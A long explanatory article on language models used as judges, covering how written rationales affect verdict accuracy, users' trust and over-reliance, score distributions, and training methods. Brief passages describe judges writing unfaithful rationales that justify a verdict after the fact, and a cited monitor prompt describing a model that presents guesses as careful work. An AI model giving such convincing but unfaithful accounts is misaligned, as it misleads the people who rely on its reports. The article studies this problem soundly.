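# Rationales from language-model judges: their effect on accuracy and on users' trust

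## What a judge's rationale is and why people ask for one

Developers widely use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade the output of other language models. A model in this role is called a judge, an LLM evaluator or an LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly compare wording with a reference answer, which is of little use for a task like writing a travel blog post, which many different texts could do well. The judge's decision, called the verdict, may be a score, a label or a choice between two outputs. Most developers also ask the judge for a rationale, a text that gives reasons for the verdict. The rationale is supposed to make judges easier to understand and trust, and to improve their verdicts.

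Much of the current practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its standard prompt shows the model a question and two answers and tells it to act as an impartial judge. The model must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) still used almost the same wording.

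One of Zheng and colleagues' cases concerns a man who buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Assistant A gives the total as $115 and Assistant B as $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged B correct and A incorrect. In its rationale, it worked out the three purchases as $100, $90 and $90, and added them up to $295. The sum is $280, so both answers are wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the problem without the two answers, it got $280. The rationale looks careful and its multiplications are right, so a reader would have to redo the addition to catch the error.

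Choosing between two outputs in this way is called pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the model scores each output by itself, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise judging takes fewer judgments, since ten outputs need only ten scores but 45 comparisons to cover every pair. Pairwise judging is better at picking up small differences. The two methods can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), points out that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, yet choose the second when comparing them directly. It may also choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

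A judge's single verdict comes from a set of probabilities. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 5 might give the score 4 a probability of 0.6, the score 3 a probability of 0.3 and the score 5 a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are its judgment distribution, and the printed score is usually either the most likely value or a random draw from that distribution.

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the verdict, called chain-of-thought, can therefore influence the verdict, while a rationale written afterwards can only justify it. In the bookshop case, GPT-4 declared B correct in its opening sentence and did the arithmetic afterwards. Many recent models also have built-in thinking, which is reasoning that their developers train them to produce before they reply. Users often see only a summary of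 this reasoning, or none of it.

The reasons a person reads need not be the text the model wrote before its verdict. In EvalAssist, an IBM tool for building and testing judges (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes an open-ended assessment of the output, then chooses a verdict with that assessment in view. Another prompt then has it condense the assessment into a few sentences, and the user sees only those sentences. A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict, including any cue that swayed it. A cue is information irrelevant to quality, such as an author's name.

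### How researchers measure a judge's accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's. When both give scores, researchers compute a correlation, which is high when the judge ranks outputs in roughly the same order as people do. A judge that scores every output one point too high can still correlate perfectly. When both choose between two outputs, researchers count how often they pick the same one.

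MT-Bench is the best-known test of the second kind. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing and role play to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. They define agreement as the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen person give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

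*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) relies less on taste. It was built for reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer, but researchers now test judges on it as well. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and for many items one can check the reason for the choice, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model prefers the chosen answer, so guessing earns 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made most of the test harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

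Agreement figures also need correcting for guessing. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges through several benchmarks and found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them by kappa, matched the human vote 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out items that people called ties, which probably account for much of the rest. On RewardBench the same model scored 96%, with a kappa of 0.90, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced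 it. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct answers.

More basically, agreement with people is an imperfect standard because people disagree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three software engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change in code, and all six gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. On every criterion in the three benchmarks, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus. Researchers usually treat the median or mean of such ratings as the truth, which He and colleagues call the "ground-truth illusion". Some of the disagreement isn't error, because several ratings can be correct depending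 on how the rater reads the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and factuality.

Disagreement among people can also make a judge look better by comparison. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues give this example themselves, and it somewhat weakens their finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. In a fairer comparison, He and colleagues measured each person's rating against the median of the other raters. On that basis, the best judge from each of the original studies fell below the human level overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent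 improvement.

Sometimes the judge and the human raters are answering different questions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, looked at how researchers use SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked judges for scores from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency or left it out. Tests with checkable answers avoid most of these problems, but they cover mathematics and code better than advice or style, where developers most need a judge.

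### Three arguments for rationales

The oldest argument for rationales is that they give insight into the judge's decisions. Zheng and colleagues list "explainability" and scalability as the two key benefits of a model judge, and Li and colleagues hold that explanations let users understand how the judge decided. In a screen from EvalAssist, the judge failed a news summary that the user had expected to pass. The rationale was that the summary merely copied the first two paragraphs of the article. The user can then decide whether copying is a fault or the criteria need rewriting.

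Another reason people ask for rationales is trust. Ashktorab and colleagues write that the design of EvalAssist "can help engender trust in the evaluation process". Their sentence mentions chain-of-thought, but the quoted phrase refers most directly to a check for position bias. The tool runs each evaluation twice with the options in a different order and marks in red any verdict that changes. Unlike a rationale, which comes with every verdict, right or wrong, the red mark appears only on verdicts that deserve suspicion.

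The third argument is that writing reasons improves the verdict. Ashktorab and colleagues have the judge write its assessment first so that it will base the verdict on that reasoning. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to solve a problem itself before grading the answers. Its failures fell from 14 out of 20 to 6 on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several further studies in which chain-of-thought raised the correlation with human scores, but object that none of them tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some did not evaluate the explanations at all, and others checked only whether they were coherent or stable.

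These arguments place different requirements on the rationale. If the aim is better reasoning, nobody has to read it. If the aim is insight into the judge, it has to be faithful. If the aim is trust, it only has to be convincing, and the bookshop rationale might well have been.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explained judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. It may, but the figures show only that people became more willing to agree with GPT-4, not how many of them had been right before. More trust is a gain only if people accept more of the right verdicts without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

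### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust in this literature is an attitude, and researchers measure it by asking people about it. In the *EvalAssist* user study, for instance, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024) had participants rate the statement "I trusted the AI evaluator to judge the responses" from 1 to 5. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by whether the person accepts the verdict or overrules it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against inferring one from the other. A person can distrust a system but have no choice but to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

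Some studies report how often people switch to the AI's answer, or how far they shift a numerical estimate towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that such figures measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate. Judging that requires knowing which verdicts were right. Over-trust is the share of wrong verdicts that people accept, and under-trust is the share of right verdicts that they reject. Raees and Papangelis call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance.

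In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, with no ties, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer then accepts or reverses each verdict.

| What the reviewer sees or does | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Over-trust | Under-trust | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 60 | 8 | 40% | 25% | 72 |
| Verdicts with persuasive rationales | 72 | 16 | 80% | 10% | 76 |
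| Verdicts with rationales that expose errors | 72 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 88 |
| Accepts everything unread | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |

The persuasive rationales double over-trust, yet they raise the number of correct final decisions from 72 to 76, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only final accuracy. They help because most of this judge's verdicts are right, so almost anything that makes the reviewer accept more of them improves her accuracy on average. She would have done better still by accepting every verdict without review. With a judge that is right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would reduce her correct decisions from about 68 to 55. Of the rationales in the table, only those that expose errors lead her to more correct decisions than she would get by accepting every verdict.

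Over-trust as defined here does not show whether the judge caused the mistake. The reviewer with persuasive rationales accepted 16 wrong verdicts, but she might have got some of those pairs wrong without any help. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Suppose that her own first choice had matched the judge's wrong verdict on 7 of the 20 pairs, and that she kept it each time. On the other 13 she was right at first but switched to the wrong answer on 9, and only those 9 errors can be attributed to the judge and its rationales.

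## How writing the rationale before the verdict can change it

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It never changes a token after adding it. If a reply gives the score before the reasons, the score therefore depends only on the prompt.

Call the prompt x, the rationale r and the verdict v. The prompt holds the instructions, the criteria and the outputs under review. In rationale-first judging, the model writes a rationale with probability p(r|x) and then gives a verdict with probability p(v|x,r), which depends on both the prompt and that rationale. Adding up over every rationale that it might have written gives the overall probability of a verdict:

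p(v|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(v|x,r)

In verdict-first judging, the model draws a verdict v from p(v|x) and then a rationale r from p(r|x,v), so the rationale depends on the verdict. If the model had drawn a verdict of 2, it would have written reasons for a 2.

In an invented example, answer A is better than answer B, and a judge that gives its verdict first picks A 65% of the time. When the same judge writes a rationale first, 70% of its rationales are sound, and after those it picks A 95% of the time. The other 30% contain a mistake, and after those it picks A 20% of the time. By the formula, its overall chance of picking A is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725, or 72.5%, so writing the rationale first helps. If only half of its rationales were sound, the chance would fall to 57.5%, and writing them first would make the judge less accurate. If 60% were sound, the order would make no difference to its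 accuracy.

A judge normally writes only one rationale, so in a single run its chance of picking A is either 0.95 or 0.2. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes this as committing to one reasoning trace, which also narrows the spread of the judge's scores. Running the judge many times and averaging its verdicts comes closer to the full sum over all possible rationales.

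A judge asked to give its rationale first may still declare a verdict before it has done the reasoning. In the bookshop case, GPT-4 declared B correct before doing the arithmetic, so the declaration could influence the sum. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes Proof-Before-Preference as a remedy. The judge writes a short note on each output under each criterion, citing passages from the source text. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores the outputs from the notes alone. The weighted scores determine the ranking. Locking the notes keeps a stated preference from shaping the evidence, though an unstated one may still bias which evidence the judge collects.

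### What the 2023 studies tested

One of the early judges described as using chain-of-thought gave scores without writing a rationale. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a list of evaluation steps from a task description and a criterion such as coherence. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covered them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. The same list then went into the prompt for every summary, and the judge replied with only a score. On SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

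In the formula, these steps are part of x. They contain no observations about individual summaries, so the small gain is evidence that more detailed instructions help, not that rationales do. When Chiang and Lee (2023) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, the steps improved the ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance but made those of fluency worse. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often merely paraphrase the criterion.

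In Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought test on mathematics questions, the judge did write about the case it was judging. But the standard prompt also asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the test doesn't compare a rationale with none. The result suggests that writing a worked solution before the verdict helps more than comparing the two answers. Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems fair because the test used ten questions.

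Even with the new prompt, GPT-4 often made exactly the same mistake in its own solution as the answers it was grading, which came earlier in the prompt and could influence its solution. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, without seeing those answers, and pasted its solution into the judge's prompt as a reference. Failures fell from 6 out of 20 to 3.

Chiang and Lee did include a judge that gave no reasons. They had ChatGPT, in a version from June 2023, rate SummEval's 1,600 summaries, 16 for each of 100 news articles, on four qualities. Their prompts shared the same task description and criteria and differed only in the closing lines:

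- The score-only prompt ended with a form marked "scores ONLY".
- An open prompt simply asked, for instance, how coherent the summary was on a scale of 1 to 5, and left the form of the reply free.
- The score-then-explanation prompt told the model to start with a rating and explain it on the next line.
- The analysis-then-score prompt told the model to start with a concise analysis and then give the rating.

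For each summary, the researchers sampled 20 replies, averaged the ratings and compared the result with the average human rating. The figures below are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
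| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

Chiang and Lee concluded that one should always ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates. They found that putting the rationale before the rating was neither significantly better nor significantly worse than putting it after.

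### The effect of the request and the effect of the text

In the score-then-explanation row, the mean correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.50, even though the explanation came after the score and cannot have improved it. The request for an explanation must have changed the score, because the request is part of the prompt. Writing the analysis first added only about 0.03 more on average, with better results for coherence and consistency but worse results for relevance. With only the first and last rows, a reader would have credited the whole gain of 0.18 to reasoning.

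Chiang and Lee suggest that requesting an explanation helps because a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to people's. Another possibility is that the "scores ONLY" prompt was simply a bad one. When they asked an open question instead, ChatGPT still mostly answered with a bare number, yet the mean correlation rose to 0.43. More than half of the gain from requesting an explanation therefore appeared without any such request.

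The analysis did have some influence of its own. The fluency prompt Liu and colleagues released was among those that departed from SummEval's original scale and criteria. When Chiang and Lee tried it, the correlation for analysis-then-score dropped significantly. They think ChatGPT follows the written criteria more closely when it analyses first, even when they are wrong for the purpose.

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) used the same three-way design but found a very different split between the effect of asking for reasons and the effect of their position. Four OpenAI models rated 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with known faults such as repetition or contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). With one prompt format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 when asked for a score alone, 3.26 when it gave reasons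 after the score, and 5.34 when it gave them before. Asking for reasons after the score therefore raised the average by 0.13 points, and moving them before the score raised it by another 2.08.

Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave similar reasons whether it wrote them before or after the score. A reader who saw only the reasons could not have told which of the two scores went with them.

The pattern didn't always hold. In the same format, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 6.74 when it gave only a score, 7.69 with reasons after the score and 7.54 with reasons before it, so nearly all of the change came from asking for reasons rather than from their position. The experiment doesn't show which scores were better, because Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't compare them with human ratings. The order mattered less when they removed some special rules from the prompt, such as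 one that told the judge to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. As with Chiang and Lee's fluency criteria, writing the reasons before the score seems to have made the judge apply its instructions more thoroughly.

### Tests of order in 2025 and 2026

Several later studies compare a rationale-first prompt with a verdict-only prompt, so they can't separate the effect of asking for a rationale from the effect of writing one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made many judges less consistent. On its harder set of cases, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

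In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback, and averaged five scores for each answer. Writing feedback first raised the correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt included neither descriptions of what each score meant nor a reference answer. When it included both, the correlation rose only from 0.664 to 0.666, probably because the descriptions and reference answer already gave the judge much of what it would otherwise have to work out in its feedback.

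Tests that change only the rationale's position give little support to rationale-first judging. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 labelled texts and had to support their labels with evidence. The task was labelling rather than grading model outputs, but the mechanism is the same. Requiring evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on one dataset and 5.0 on another, and had little effect on the other three. Putting the evidence before the label brought no further benefit. Most of the significant differences for GPT-4 favoured giving the label first, and the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

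Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the order of critique and verdict affects judges. Each judge decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion, giving a critique and then the verdict, the verdict and then a critique, or the verdict alone. Verdict-then-critique was the most accurate in five of the eight combinations of two judges, two answering models and two subjects. Judges passed more of the answers that met the criterion when they gave the verdict before the critique than when they gave it after, but they also passed more that didn't, so part of the difference is leniency. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models, which may share the judges' mistakes.

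Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train other models. Verdict-then-critique produced the best-scoring model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, which has three billion parameters. They suggest that a wrong critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. In the invented example above, a weak judge would be one whose rationales are sound less than 60% of the time. They also found that, in seven of the eight settings, critiques supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote them after it. This is expected when a judge writes reasons to fit its verdict, and it is not evidence that the verdict was right.

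Some developers deliberately ask for the verdict first. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on automated security analysis for mobile networks, the judge must print four scores with no visible reasoning before them, and then a short rationale, so that the rationale cannot influence the scores.

Some researchers skip the rationale and read the verdict from the probabilities of the reply's first token, which takes little compute because the model needn't write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that this can misrepresent the judge. Three judges from the Qwen3 family did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first token on those pairs mostly returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. Across 924 of them, swapping the two answers changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% when the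 judge could finish its reply. An experiment that uses forced verdicts as its "no rationale" condition may therefore overstate the rationale's usefulness, at least on measures of position bias. Overall accuracy moved by less than a point in seven of ten conditions.

Villuri and colleagues also found that on up to 5.5% of pairs, the judge opened its reply with one letter and then gave the other after reasoning. The reasoning came too late to change the first letter but produced a second verdict, so the result depends on which one the developer's program records.

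### What built-in thinking changes

The ChatGPT and GPT-4 versions in the 2023 experiments had no built-in thinking. Whatever reasoning they put into words was in the reply, and the prompt could place it before or after the score. A model with built-in thinking writes a further text, t, before the reply begins. The earlier formula still applies, with t in the place of r:

p(v|x) = Σ_t p(t|x) p(v|x,t)

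A judge with built-in thinking may now reason for pages before its verdict, even when the verdict is the first thing the user sees. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) contains a judge prompt that forbids any explanation and demands a single integer from 0 to 9. Such a judge can obey the prompt and still reason at length before giving the digit. A prompt like the one in *AutoSec-RAN* keeps the visible rationale from influencing the scores, but if the model thinks before it replies, the scores still depend on reasoning that the reader doesn't see.

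A judge model that thinks before answering writes its visible rationale as a separate text. It can draw on its thinking, and perhaps on the verdict, but it doesn't have to repeat the steps that led to the verdict. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) checks for such mismatches by having a second model compare a reasoning model's internal reasoning with its visible explanation. The second model's instructions describe a model that guesses in its thinking and then presents the answer as the result of careful work. Even if thinking makes a judge more accurate, as it does on some tasks, the gain isn't necessarily due to the visible rationale.

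If a judge model has already reached its verdict while thinking, moving the visible rationale from before the verdict to after it may change nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't help the judge. To measure what the visible rationale contributes, the experimenter has to vary its position with thinking switched off. Repeating the test with thinking on then shows whether the rationale adds anything to the reasoning the model has already done.

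## How a rationale narrows the spread of scores

Two common ways to turn a judgment distribution into a single score are to take its mode or its mean. The mode is the most likely score, which the judge prints under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most likely next token. The mean is the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability.

In an invented example, a judge scores two outputs from 1 to 10 without writing a rationale.

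| Output | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 7 | 6.60 |

The judge's most likely score was the same for outputs A and B, but A's mean score was 0.85 points higher because the judge's second most likely score was an 8 for A and a 6 for B.

Now suppose the judge first writes a rationale for each output, after which it is almost certain to give a 7. A has a 0.98 probability of a 7 and 0.02 of an 8, while B has 0.98 for a 7 and 0.02 for a 6. The means are now 7.02 and 6.98, so A still leads, but by only 0.04 points, and a slightly different rationale could reverse the order. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, has fallen from about 0.5 to 0.14 for both outputs.

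Whether to take the mode or the mean of the distribution depends on which errors matter. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) explains that the mode is most likely to match the exact score, while the mean minimises the expected squared error. If A's true score is 7 with probability 0.55 and 8 with probability 0.45, answering 7 has an expected squared error of 0.45, and answering 7.45 has one of about 0.25. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average true score, given the prompt and the rationale, also maximises Pearson correlation, which many judge studies report. The judge's own mean has this advantage only to the extent that its probabilities are realistic.

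### Scores with and without an explanation

Wang and colleagues tested how a rationale affects the mean and the mode of a judge's scores. They ran four judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench. They used two versions of each prompt, one requesting a brief explanation before the verdict and one requesting the verdict alone. The mean consistently did better than the mode, whether the judges scored answers separately or compared them.

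When the judges scored answers separately and the researchers used the mean, the prompt without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% with the explanation to 79.3% without it. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to a narrower score distribution, with a smaller standard deviation, when the judge explains first. Before the judge writes anything, its probabilities can reflect several possible assessments of the answer. After it has written one assessment, the score mostly follows from that text, even if everything in it is true, so the mean moves close to the mode and loses most of its advantage.

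Part of the loss may come from the request for an explanation, but the narrowing makes the text itself the more likely cause.

The result reversed when small judges chose directly between two answers. They depended on the rationale for this task, and without it Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Guessing would score 50%, so the judge may have failed at the format as well as the judging. Its developers had trained it to write its reasoning before its verdict, and a prompt for the verdict alone didn't match that training. A direct choice also requires the judge to work out how two texts differ, which may be too much for a small model to do before its first token. A wide distribution is of little use to a judge that can't do the task without writing first, and that ability depends on the task as well as the model.

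Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B date from 2024, and the 2026 studies of newer judges repeat only parts of the experiment. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used six small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, the mean tracked human ratings better than the mode in most valid runs. *JudgeMoE* varied the score range and the way of reading the score, so it supports using the mean but doesn't test the effect of a rationale.

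The *REAL* experiments come closer to testing the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its reasoning first, then compared the score it printed with the mean of its probability distribution over scores. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 0.436 for the printed score and 0.437 for the mean. The correlations would be this close if the reasoning had left almost all the probability on one score. The distribution still held a little extra information, since Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.474 for the printed score and 0.488 for the mean.

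Scores from judges with built-in thinking seem to narrow in the same way. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the verdict distribution as sharply peaked once the model has written its thinking, and cites Wang and colleagues for this. If so, telling such a judge to omit its visible rationale won't restore the spread. But neither this study nor *REAL* compares a current judge with and without reasoning, so the 30-to-10 result may not hold for stronger models.

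### What several rationales can recover

The narrowing doesn't always destroy the information in the distribution. A judge's overall probability of giving a score is a sum over all the rationales it might write, as in the earlier formula, so the variance of its scores (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

Var(v|x) = E_r[Var(v|x,r)] + Var_r(E[v|x,r])

The first part of the score's total variance is the variance that remains after the judge has written a rationale, averaged over the possible rationales. The second part is the variance of the mean score across rationales. A developer cannot estimate the second part from the score probabilities in a single run.

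Suppose that 55% of the possible rationales for output A in the example always lead to a score of 7, and the other 45% always lead to an 8. Once a rationale is written, the score has no spread, but the scores still average 7.45 over many runs. If B's rationales similarly divide between 7 and 6, one run for each output puts A ahead 67% of the time and produces a tie the other 33%. Averaging the scores from five runs for each output lowers the chance of a tie to 0.4%.

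If instead every rationale for A and every rationale for B leads to a score of 7, the difference between A and B disappears from both parts of the variance, and no number of runs will recover it.

A rationale may narrow the spread partly by removing noise. In their GPT-4o experiment, Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how well the five scores for each answer agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. When the prompt included a full set of score descriptions and a reference answer, written feedback barely changed alpha (0.912 without it, 0.908 with it). When the prompt had neither, feedback raised alpha from 0.833 to 0.896, and the more consistent scores also correlated better with human scores.

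### Training a judge to reason and still use the mean

*TRACT* is a training method that lets a judge write a rationale and still give a graded score. After the judge writes its rationale, the program calculates the mean score from the probabilities the judge gives to the scores 1 to 5, instead of taking the printed score. The training also has to change, because ordinary training treats scores as unrelated words. If the right score is 1, it penalises probability on a 2 as heavily as on a 5. *TRACT* adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the judge's mean and the right score, while also training the judge to write the rationale.

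In the first stage of training, the model learns from about 100,000 examples with rationales and scores by GPT-4. It then writes its own rationales for the same examples, and Chiang and colleagues pair these with GPT-4's original scores. In the second stage, they start again from the original model and train it on the new pairs.

The second stage is needed because a judge trained on another model's rationales may score inaccurately when it uses its own. After the first stage, the judge's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 both with the rationales in its new training data and with newly written ones. Skipping the second stage lowered the average correlation on the test sets from 0.650 to 0.556.

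The main results for Mistral-7B, averaged over four test sets, separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of how the score is trained and read.

| Training | Rationale first | Score used | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Printed | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | Yes | Printed | 0.557 |
| Squared error | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| *TRACT* | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

Adding a rationale raised the correlation by 0.069 when the judge was trained in the ordinary way and its printed score was used. With squared-error training and the mean, a rationale added only 0.027. The judge that used the mean without giving reasons also beat the one that gave reasons and used the printed score. Better use of the probabilities could therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of a rationale, though the best judge used both. GPT-4 supplied the training scores and some of the test scores, so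 the table partly measures how well Mistral-7B learned to imitate GPT-4.

Using the mean is not enough by itself. Mistral-7B, with none of this training and no rationale, reached a correlation of only 0.247 using the mean. But the mean can still help after a rationale. Chiang and colleagues trained a judge in the ordinary way on rationales that the model itself had written. When this judge wrote its reasoning first, using the mean instead of the printed score raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617. The difference was far larger than for the untrained Qwen3-8B in *REAL*, so the amount of useful spread left after a rationale seems to depend heavily on the judge and its training.

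### Averaging over several rationales

*TRACT* needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for their own models. A developer without them can run the judge several times and average the scores. Single scores are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) took ten scores for each response and found that at least one in five of them differed from the most frequent score.

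Yamauchi and colleagues compared four ways of getting a final score from GPT-4o, measuring how well each method's scores correlated with human scores. They used the prompt with score descriptions and a reference answer.

| Method | With written feedback | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one score | 0.635 | 0.636 |
| Most frequent of five | 0.647 | 0.643 |
| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.651 |
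| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.664 |

Averaging five scores added about 0.03 whether or not the judge wrote feedback. Yamauchi and colleagues think the average does best because it can fall between 4 and 5, whereas a vote or a median of five scores has to be one or the other. They recommend averaging scores without feedback when the criteria are clear, since this performs about as well and costs less. If the judge's probabilities for each score are available, a single run without feedback can replace the five, because the developer can use them to calculate the mean that the five scores only estimate.

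Training can remove most of the need for repeated runs. When Chiang and colleagues increased the number of rationales per answer from one to five, the judge with ordinary training improved steadily, while the *TRACT* judge hardly changed. The *TRACT* judge with one rationale still beat the ordinary judge with several. *REAL* extends *TRACT* with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.679 from one rationale and 0.681 from either four or ten. Squared-error training probably makes the mean score depend less on which rationale the judge writes.

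For pairwise judging, the usual equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of more than 10,000 repeated judgments, estimates that a 100-question test has about 14 wrong pairwise outcomes with a single run of the judge and about 5 with a majority vote over 11 runs. Voting can only remove errors that vary between runs, so if most of the rationales the judge might produce favour the longer answer for its length, the majority vote will too.

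A majority vote also discards the size of the majority, much as the mode discards the rest of the distribution. Dadkhahi and colleagues point out that it treats a 5-to-4 split and a 9-to-0 split alike. They instead compute a margin for each set of votes, ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1)), where a and b are the numbers of votes for each answer. The margin is 0.09 for 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. They then use a small set of human-labelled examples to learn how to convert the margin and the share of tied votes into probabilities that the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two tie. The method picks a winner only if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise declares a tie.

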